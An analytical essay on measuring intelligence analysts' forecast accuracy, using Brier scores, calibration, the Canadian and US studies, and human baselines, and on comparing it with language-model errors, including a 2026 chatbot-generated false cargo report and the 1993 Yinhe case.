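# Human analyst error rates as the baseline for judging language models in intelligence work

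## Intelligence analysis and how its errors are measured

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning collected information (agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images) into judgments that officials and commanders can use. In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes it as delegation, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and needs an intelligence service to observe and interpret on their behalf. Analysis aims to reduce uncertainty, but some always remains, and analysts are sometimes wrong.

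Agencies now give parts of this work to language models, which also make mistakes. Judging whether those mistakes are acceptable requires a standard. One candidate is the human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. This standard can be used only if someone has measured how well people do the task.

### What analysts produce and who reviews it

Analysts write descriptions (a brigade has moved to the border), explanations (why it moved), warnings (it may attack) and forecasts (the chance that it attacks before June). Their products range from a quick email to the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Estimate, which representatives of all the relevant US agencies usually write together. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses "estimate" for any published assessment of uncertainty about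 the present or the future. By this definition, a conclusion that somebody draws from an intercepted phone call is usually an estimate, but the transcript of the call is not.

Forecasts that name an event and a date are easier to check than descriptions or explanations, because one only has to wait. A description can be checked if inspectors, defectors or captured archives later provide the facts. Explanations can seldom be checked, since several motives can fit the same behaviour and the people involved may never give an honest account of theirs.

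Many people review intelligence analysis before and after it goes out. According to a research brief from the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons prompted Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluation of the agencies' products. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. Each agency must run its own review programme, ODNI conducts a periodic review across all of them, and an ombuds hears complaints about bias or political pressure.

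These reviews mostly grade tradecraft, the quality of the analyst's method: whether the author described the sources, separated evidence from assumption and considered alternatives. The directive also lists accurate judgment among its standards. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a team can use excellent tradecraft and still get the answer wrong, and they knew of no US system that tracked how often that happened. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report that many in the agencies resist measuring accuracy and prefer critical review.

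A recent dispute involved the same kind of review. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products from the past decade, after an outside advisory board had reviewed hundreds. It cited poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. A former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief read the three reports that the agency released and, in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, reported finding clear judgments, cited reporting and no advocacy. Neither side based its argument on whether the judgments had turned out to be correct.

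### What language models do in this work

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It answers a request by predicting one word after another.

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI systems will help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and triage incoming material so that analysts see the important items first, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He also said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. These included work on data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

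Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reports only that AI generated the document, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part, and The Decoder, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. None of the three gives the report's subject, or mentions whether anyone reviewed it before it circulated or whether its judgments proved correct. The disclosure is evidence of the CIA's willingness to try this, but not of the report's quality. That willingness comes from the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, who is quoted in DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) as saying that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

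Some prospective users are more wary. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit says that models that search a document collection before answering are exceptionally good at quick overviews but prone to hallucination (presenting false statements as fact). It says they may also cite sources that do not exist and can produce different outputs from the same input, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way. The unit is comparing the models with an imagined analyst, and comparing them with real analysts requires measures that apply to both.

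### Error rates, misses and false alarms

The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of checkable judgments that turn out wrong. It is easy to misread because it combines misses, which are events that happen without a warning, and false alarms, which are warnings that no event follows.

Suppose two analysts watch the same 100 governments, of which 10 will fall within the year. The first warns about none of them and misses all 10 collapses, for an error rate of 10 per cent. The second warns about 25 and catches 8 of the collapses. That leaves 17 false alarms and 2 misses, for an error rate of 19 per cent. The first analyst has the lower error rate, but hardly anyone would want to employ an analyst who misses every collapse.

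Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, explain the trade-off with a similar case. Some unstable regimes look stable and some stable ones look unstable, so where the evidence overlaps, an analyst cannot avoid error and can only choose which kind to risk. Two equally able analysts may set different thresholds for raising the alarm, and the one with the lower threshold will catch more collapses but also raise more false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers think that agencies alternate between the two, lowering the threshold when critics punish a miss and raising it again after a false alarm. Moving the threshold does not improve the analysis, and analysts can reduce both kinds of error at once only by getting better at telling stable regimes from unstable ones. Comparing a person's error rate with a machine's therefore means little without knowing how each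 divides into misses and false alarms.

### Scoring probabilities

Many judgments are probabilities, and a single probability is hard to call right or wrong. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual remedy is to score many such judgments together.

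The most common tool is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. A forecaster who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

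The squaring makes honesty the best policy. An analyst who really believes in a 0.8 chance and reports it can expect an average score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Rounding up to certainty would give an expected score of 0.20, which is worse. (Some studies add up the squared differences for the event and for its non-occurrence, as the forecasting tournaments in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* did. Scores on that version are twice as large, so one should check which version a study uses before comparing numbers.)

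The score depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen, so about 70 per cent of the things an analyst calls 70 per cent likely should occur. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with a meteorologist who works where it rains one day in ten and forecasts a 10 per cent chance of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they do not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

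Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare predicting coin flips, where the best possible forecaster averages 0.25, with predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace, where the best possible forecaster averages about 0.071. The second score is far better because the base rate (the frequency of an event or outcome in the whole set of cases) is different, not because the forecaster is more skilful. Anyone who consistently gives rare events a low probability will average a low Brier score.

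The skill score corrects for this. It is the improvement of a forecaster's Brier score over that of always stating the base rate, and *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, a paper on predicting which scientific findings will hold up, computes it as

$$\text{skill} = \frac{BS_0 - BS}{BS_0}$$

where $BS_0$ is the score from always stating the base rate. The meteorologist has a Brier score of 0.09, which is also $BS_0$, and so a skill of zero. Now take a colleague who, over 100 days with 10 days of rain, says 40 per cent on 20 days (it rains on 8 of them) and 2.5 per cent on the other 80 (it rains on 2). This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.0675, for a skill of 0.25. Skill can be negative too. One method in the replication paper scored 0.394 on psychology experiments, for a skill of −0.784, so that simply stating the base rate would have done much better.

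*How to measure metacognition* breaks the Brier score into $O + C - R$, where $O$ is the variance of the outcomes, $C$ is the calibration error and $R$ is the resolution, which increases with discrimination. Always stating the base rate gives a Brier score of $O$, so the skill score is $(R - C)/O$. A forecaster, human or machine, therefore beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds calibration error.

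Bias is error that leans in one direction across many judgments, as when analysts on one desk overrate every threat. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different people or by the same person at different times. If two analysts read the same file and one estimates a probability of 30 per cent while the other estimates 70, the difference is noise, and at least one of them must be badly off. Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise but does not reduce a bias they share. Researchers can measure noise without knowing the truth, by giving the same file to several people and comparing their answers.

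### Turning words into numbers

All of this arithmetic needs numbers, and analysts mostly write words. Directive 203 fixes what the words should mean:

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
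| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids stating a likelihood and a confidence level (such as "high confidence") in the same sentence, because likelihood refers to the event and confidence to the basis for the judgment. It is unclear how closely analysts follow the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst claims, from his own recollection, that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used it.

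Even when an analyst uses the scale's terms correctly, each term covers a range of probabilities, so the scorer must choose a number. If an event that an analyst called "likely" happens, the forecast scores 0.20 when "likely" is taken as 55 per cent and 0.04 when it is taken as 80. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest using the middle of each range, or having several raters read each estimate and averaging the numbers they infer. The number also depends on which scale is used. Friedman and Zeckhauser read "very unlikely" as about 21 per cent on the evenly spaced scale in use before 2015, whereas the middle of the present range is 12.5 per cent. David Mandel, who scored real intelligence forecasts with the former analyst Alan Barnes, reports an example in Policy Options in which the same phrase counted as 1 in 10.

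Readers face the same problem as scorers, and they disagree about what such words mean. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, then wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, where they also tested how much accuracy is lost by using words instead of numbers. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into coarse bins like those of the official vocabulary, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

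### Why the truth is often missing

Scoring a judgement also requires knowing the outcome, which researchers call ground truth, and in intelligence it is often unavailable. One reason is secrecy. In 2007 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. This was a claim about the past, so somebody in Tehran presumably knew whether it was true, but Friedman and Zeckhauser note that there was not enough information to prove it. Sometimes the answer does not exist yet. Sherman Kent, who led the board that produced the US national estimates from 1952 to 1967, discusses in *Words of Estimative Probability* a briefer's guess about whether a foreign government will lengthen the runways at an airfield, a decision the government may not have made yet.

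Vague wording removes more cases, because a statement like "We assess that the regime faces growing pressure" has no date and no outcome that would refute it. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found 2,013 codable forecasts among 3,622 drawn from real reports, so its scores describe little more than half of the sample.

A good warning is hard to score because it may prevent the event it predicts. Tetlock and Mellers observe that if an agency had held usable information about the 11 September attacks, they would not have happened. A scorer who knew only the outcome would then have recorded the warning as a false alarm. An analyst who had put the chance of an attack at 0.8 would have received a squared-error score of 0.64, which indicates a bad forecast, even though the report might have been the most valuable of the year.

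The number of judgments to score seems a further obstacle, though a weaker one. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, reckoned in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up with new judgments if each checked one a day. Smith's figure implies about 1,250 judgments a year, so they would have to work weekends, but the workload would still be manageable. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, have since scored more than 1,500 forecasts from about six years of one unit's work, and found high calibration and discrimination.

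## The argument for comparing models with analysts instead of perfection

Scores like those of Mandel and Barnes make it possible to ask whether a language model does a piece of analytic work worse than the people who do it now. One argument holds that this is the right question, and that a list of the model's mistakes cannot answer it. The argument has four premises:

1. The choice is between available ways of doing the work, and none of them is free of error.
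2. Analysts' error rates are known and are not negligible.
3. The model's error rate on the same task is known and is no higher.
4. Equal error rates mean equal harm.

If all four hold, a model's failures are not by themselves a reason to reject it, because rejecting it would hand the work back to people who fail at least as often and do as much damage when they fail. An agency could still turn the model down if it cost too much or leaked secrets.

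Premises 2 and 3 need measurements for each task, because scoring analysts on forecasting and a model on translation doesn't show which is better at either. Opponents mostly attack premise 4, since analysts and models can have equal error rates but make very different errors. People in authority do sometimes ask for work without errors, so premise 1 is worth stating even though it looks obvious.

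After press reports of AI failures in US operations, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. They said that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. No agency has kept all of its analysts' own errors out of the intelligence it disseminates. The senators were writing about what agencies send out after review, and they were most worried about intelligence that might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed country, where a very strict rule is easy to defend. But an agency that cannot eliminate errors still has to choose between procedures that each let some through, and a target of zero does not help it choose.

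CIA director Ratcliffe was right in mid-2026 that no risk-free approach exists, but he drew a very different lesson from it. DiMolfetta quotes him as continuing, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." This does not follow, because an agency can accept that every option carries risk and still spend a year measuring the risks before it picks one. His remark also covers only half of premise 1, because he was talking about the risks of adopting new tools, and the argument also depends on the risks of carrying on without them.

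Comparing machines with people has some precedent in intelligence work. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley firm that collected and analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking long before the generative AI boom, with results that far exceeded those of human-only analysis. This is the right kind of comparison, but finding more suspects shows only that the firm missed fewer traffickers. A full comparison would also need to include how many of the suspects were innocent.

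### Formulas and experts

Psychologists had this dispute decades before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would pass a course, a parolee would reoffend or a patient would recover. The studies compared experts, who weighed the facts of a case in their heads, with formulas that gave each fact a fixed weight and added up the results. In all but one study, the formulas did about as well as the experts or better.

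*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) again compared experts with mechanical methods, this time across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. A mechanical method is any fixed procedure that turns the facts of a case into a prediction. These methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The two were roughly equal in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the mechanical methods.

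The formulas only needed to make fewer errors than the people making the same judgments. If a formula is wrong about 35 per cent of parolees and the parole board is wrong about 40 per cent, the formula is the better choice. A critic who lists only the formula's failures has not shown that the board is better.

The formulas succeed partly because they always treat the same facts the same way, whereas an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next. Meehl also described a case in which one should overrule a formula. If it predicts from a professor's habits that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, an observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Such exceptions are probably more common in intelligence than in parole decisions, since analysts often deal with leaders and crises that have few precedents.

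These results support comparing language models with analysts, but they are weak evidence about which would perform better. Researchers usually fitted the formulas to hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, and a model summarising intercepts has seldom had that kind of training on the task. A language model can also invent a prior criminal conviction, which a formula cannot do. And it may give different answers to the same question, so it may lack the consistency that is a formula's main advantage.

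### Reactions to a machine's mistakes

People may not use a machine even if it is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants could earn money for accurate forecasts. The tasks included using applications to predict how well business students would do, and ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's (their own or another participant's). Before choosing, some of them saw the model's forecasts and the actual results, including the model's mistakes.

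The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. US national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

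An agency that drops a model after one embarrassing report could be repeating the error of Dietvorst's participants. But it could also be right, because those participants had a model with a demonstrably better record, and agencies mostly lack such a record for theirs. A model's mistake can also be more informative than a person's if it comes from a fault that will recur in every similar case. The experiments still give agencies a reason to distrust their first reaction to a machine's failure and to check it against measured error rates where those exist.

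### Which alternatives are available

The choice is seldom between a model and an analyst working alone, because colleagues review important drafts and the CIA plans to have models assist its analysts. Premise 1 can still apply if one compares whole procedures, such as an analyst with review against an analyst with a model and the same review.

Whether a model appears as accurate as analysts can depend on whether their judgments are compared before or after review. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts and a model each get 10 per cent of their draft judgments wrong, and that reviewers catch six in ten of the analysts' errors but only three in ten of the model's, perhaps because the model writes more fluently. Then 4 per cent of the analysts' draft judgments would be wrong and pass review, compared with 7 per cent of the model's.

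A tool may also change the habits of the person who uses it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it without enough checking. If they are right, evaluators have to test analysts and models together, because separate tests can't establish the error rate of an analyst who uses a model.

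Another objection is that a model does far more work than a person, so the same error rate produces more errors. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that, according to the US defence department, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service, and had sent it tens of millions of prompts within five months. If 1 per cent of 20 million answers were wrong, that would be 200,000 wrong answers, though most of them presumably concerned low-risk tasks.

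Whether the extra errors matter depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra work. Suppose 100,000 cargo manifests arrive in a year, one ship in 1,000 carries forbidden goods, and analysts have time to read 1,000 manifests. Suppose also that the analysts and the model each catch 90 per cent of the ships carrying forbidden goods among those they examine, and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest.

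| | Manifests read | Guilty ships found | Guilty ships missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 1,000 | about 1 | about 99 | about 10 |
| Model | 100,000 | about 90 | about 10 | about 999 |

At identical rates, the model raises a hundred times as many false alarms and also finds about 89 more of the ships that matter. The objection is strong when applied to the 999 alarms, because somebody should check each one before anybody boards a ship, and buying a model doesn't provide the people to do that. The volume is dangerous if alarms lead straight to action, but if they lead only to a second look, the model could be well worth having, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

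Another difference is that an agency can question, retrain or dismiss an analyst who gets something badly wrong. It can withdraw or alter a chatbot but cannot hold it responsible. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives the usual reply that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the product accountable for it. This settles whom to blame, but it is a poor safeguard if that person had no time to check the work or cannot reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

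Accountability also doesn't reliably make people more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers argue that punishing analysts for a miss mostly makes them quicker to issue the next warning. So this objection supports requiring a named person to sign every product and be able to defend it, but it gives little reason to prefer a procedure that is wrong more often.

Some industries demand more of machines than of people. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require airliner designers to show that any catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. Regulators don't hold pilots to that standard. By the same reasoning, perhaps models should have to do much better than analysts.

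This is compatible with premise 1, which covers what to compare a model with but not how much better the model must be. An agency could use the human baseline and still insist that a model make half as many errors as its analysts. But the harm done by a strict standard depends on the field. If an airliner fails certification, its passengers can usually take another one, whereas a manifest may go unread if the model isn't allowed to read it. The better argument from aviation concerns premise 4. Thousands of aircraft share one design, so a single fault can appear in all of them, just as it can in the many copies of a model.

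### Two Chinese ships

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that US forces prepared that spring, during the war with Iran, to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the other outlets repeated CNN's account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of the sources said that armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said that aircraft were already in the air.

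The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about some reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, published tests of commercial models are at least relevant to the tools analysts use.

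The analyst then used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. It looked like any other report, The Maritime Executive notes, and commanders treated it as accurate. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong and called the operation off. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with finding the error, while The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst.

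CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, so the public has only the sources' word that the report was "entirely false". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, and two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the episode when they requested a White House briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

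In late July 1993 the US government made a similar mistake without a language model. It alleged that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship on a scheduled run from Tianjin to Kuwait, was carrying two chemical weapons precursors, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. US officials cited the ship's manifest. China investigated and denied the charge, but US officials dismissed the denial.

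The United States acted on this mistaken intelligence by following the *Yinhe* with warships and aircraft and pressing countries in the region not to let it dock. As a result, the ship spent 24 days in international waters and ran short of water and fuel. It docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia on 27 August, where a joint Saudi and American team searched the cargo and found no precursors. On 4 September the American, Chinese and Saudi governments signed a statement confirming this. The United States refused to apologise, saying that it had acted in good faith on intelligence from multiple sources.

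The cause of the 1993 error is still unclear. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, argued that the chemicals had been on the ship's initial manifest but that Chinese customs had restricted them. If so, the intelligence matched the initial manifest but not the ship's actual cargo. Some American officials suspected that China had planted the information to embarrass Washington, but they had no evidence.

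The *Yinhe* case shows that people can make this kind of error without a language model, even when they have several sources. A false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo therefore cannot, on its own, show that a language model is unfit for the work. The 1993 error also lasted longer and went further in public, because only a search of the cargo could settle the matter, while in 2026 officials needed only to recheck the intelligence. However, the 2026 report brought armed personnel close to boarding a ship during a war, whereas in 1993 a senior official had conceded that boarding the *Yinhe* for an inspection would be illegal. That difference may have more to do with the circumstances than with who made the error.

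Nobody knows how an unaided analyst would have read the 2026 manifest. The analyst might have identified the cargo correctly, made the same mistake or never looked at the ship. Giving the same file to a dozen analysts without a chatbot would be an easy way to find out, at least for this case.

Two cases also cannot give an error rate without the total number of assessments. No public figures show how many cargo assessments analysts made with chatbots in 2026 or without them in 1993, or how many were wrong without anyone noticing, so the rate of false reports could be one in 50 or one in 50,000. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, which suggests more errors but does not supply the missing total. The two cases are also a poor sample of ordinary work, because they became known only after one nearly caused a conflict and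 the other caused a diplomatic row. An agency would have to check about 1,500 randomly chosen assessments to measure an error rate of around 1 per cent to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. That is roughly the number of forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored.

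## How accurate analysts' forecasts are

Mandel and Barnes could score so many forecasts because the analysts they studied, unusually, gave them numerical probabilities. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat put these numbers in the internal versions of their reports. For example, an analyst wrote 1/10 beside a sentence calling it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. The finished reports, which went to senior officials across the Canadian government, gave the forecasts only in words.

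At least for forecasts, this Canadian record is probably the best public evidence on premise 2 (that analysts' error rates are known and not negligible).

### A Canadian unit that used numbers

The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. Mandel and Barnes set aside the rest, which explained events or were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). They also dropped 372 forecasts in which the analysts had used words like "could" or "might" instead of numbers. Two experts from outside the division then looked up what had happened and found a clear outcome for 1,562 of the remaining forecasts. After Mandel and Barnes removed 48 more, mostly the work of teams, 1,514 forecasts were left.

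The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of these cases, an error rate of 6 per cent. The two experts agreed on only 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts they both checked, so a few of the analysts' apparent errors and successes may be the checkers' mistakes. The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.240, which gives the analysts a skill score of 0.69.

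The analysts' discrimination was very good. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that did not, there was a 94 per cent chance that the analysts had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened. Their calibration was also good, with a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probability and the actual frequency.

Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy, although people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a professional norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their assessments to managers and sceptical officials. Even so, the analysts gave very few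 probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent, so they weren't just calling everything a toss-up.

Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct after the fact. Mandel and Barnes pushed each forecast $f$ towards 0 or 1 with the formula

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

where a larger $a$ gives a stronger push. At $a = 2.2$, a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.92, and the typical gap falls from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 because it suited these same forecasts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones, and they advise other agencies not to copy it before studying their own record. The formula also leaves the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help an analyst who gives high probabilities to the wrong events.

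Senior analysts, mostly those with more than four years in the unit, scored 95 per cent on the same random-pair measure of discrimination, against 91 per cent for junior analysts. Scores were 97 per cent for easier forecasts and 91 per cent for harder ones. An agency comparing a model with its analysts therefore has to decide which analysts and which questions to use.

The analysts' 6 per cent error rate is for forecasts that a manager had checked, often after the analyst had consulted other experts. A fair comparison would therefore use the error rate of a model's work after review.

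Later Canadian studies found similar results. Mandel and Barnes had to translate analysts' words into numbers for the 2,013 codable forecasts in their larger sample, and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and reported high accuracy whether or not the analysts had used numbers. They also found that much of the accuracy is lost if readers rely on their own interpretation of words like "likely". All of these results come from one research programme on forecasts produced by and for one government, so they are weak evidence about analysts elsewhere.

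### US reports

The US evidence is thinner and harder to interpret, because the reports contain few numbers and researchers have had to infer them. Lehner and colleagues did this for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in 2010. Several reviewers read a report and wrote down the probability it seemed to imply for an event. Five of them read a judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, and put the implied probability that they would not be at between 70 and 85 per cent. The researchers averaged these estimates and asked other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, what had happened. One expert thought this forecast had been wrong and another could not tell.

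Across ten products, the experts could judge whether 144 events had occurred. The calibration was reasonable, with an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the assigned probabilities and how often the events occurred. Of the 34 events to which the reviewers had assigned a probability of 80 per cent, 28 occurred, but only 7 of the 15 assigned 60 per cent did. The products were slightly overconfident overall, the opposite of what Mandel and Barnes found in Canada. Lehner and his co-authors had predicted that analysts, lacking systematic feedback, would develop an illusion of accuracy, but conceded that the results did not fit.

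However, only two of the ten products were National Intelligence Estimates. The other eight came from the private firms Jane's and STRATFOR, so the study contains very little government analysis. Lehner and his co-authors also warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

A later study found much worse results, even though it used much better material. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that US agencies had published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports were highly regarded, and each gave the consensus of expert analysts from several agencies. The study compared these forecasts with those of the intelligence community's prediction market, a classified website where employees traded shares in events using points instead of money. Shares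 trading at 30 points out of 100 imply a 30 per cent chance of the event.

The researchers had to turn the reports' statements into specific questions. In a typical (fictional) passage, analysts cannot rule out that one group will confront another group's militia. The researchers could turn this into a question about whether the two groups would have a "lethal confrontation", defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, by a certain date. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports gave their own probability for each event, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. At the end they gave their own probability again.

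The probabilities implied by the reports differed from the outcome (0 or 1) by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market's. Both were poorly calibrated and overestimated the chance that events would occur. The reports seemed to give 24 events about a 70 per cent chance, and 8 of them occurred. Of the 22 events they seemed to give about a 50 per cent chance, only 2 occurred.

These figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened, so forecasting 18 per cent every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.15. Scores reconstructed from the published calibration figures are roughly 0.22 for the reports and 0.14 for the market. Relative to the constant 18 per cent forecast, the reports' skill was about −0.5 and the market's was barely above zero. Nobody knew the base rate in advance, but this is still a very poor result for some of the best-regarded reports in the US system.

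Overly strict questions don't seem to explain the errors. The average error was no smaller, at 0.427, on the 28 questions that stayed close to the reports' own vague wording. Other questions were stricter than the reports, for example in treating "cannot rule out" a confrontation as a forecast of 100 deaths.

### The dispute over the prediction market

Newer information does not seem to explain much of the market's advantage, even though its prices changed daily and the reports were at least 13 days old when trading on their questions opened. When Stastny and Lehner asked the readers to allow for recent events as well, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394. The market's advantage was also smaller when the delay between report and trading was longer, whereas newer information should have made it larger.

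A more serious objection concerns the five readers. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019), David Mandel reanalysed the data and calculated these Brier scores:

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
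| The same estimate, allowing for recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

(These differ from the reconstructed scores above because Mandel counted each reader's answer separately.)

The five readers, each working alone, forecast about as accurately as the market. That is odd if the market beat the reports because it pooled many people's forecasts. Mandel argues that the problem was the readers' task, which was to estimate what each report implied. Their estimates correlated with their own prior opinions ($r = 0.52$), and readers who were poor forecasters themselves also made the reports look poor. The readers' personal scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the apparent quality of the US reports depended a lot on who read them.

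Stastny and Lehner had anticipated part of this criticism. They answered the charge of unfairness by noting that analysts normally express forecasts in words, and that earlier studies had arguably been unfair in the other direction by making experts produce numbers. They also reported that the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the estimates differed by 50 points or more.

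Mandel is probably right that the study doesn't measure what the reports' writers believed. But officials also have to work out what a report implies, and if experienced analysts get it this wrong, officials may do no better. The study is therefore better evidence about what readers take from the reports than about the writers' forecasting ability, and an agency might care about either. The reports were also useful in a way that their implied forecasts don't show. In 32 of the 37 instances where a reader moved away from a report's apparent conclusion after reading it, the reader became more accurate, presumably because the report's evidence was better than its forecast.

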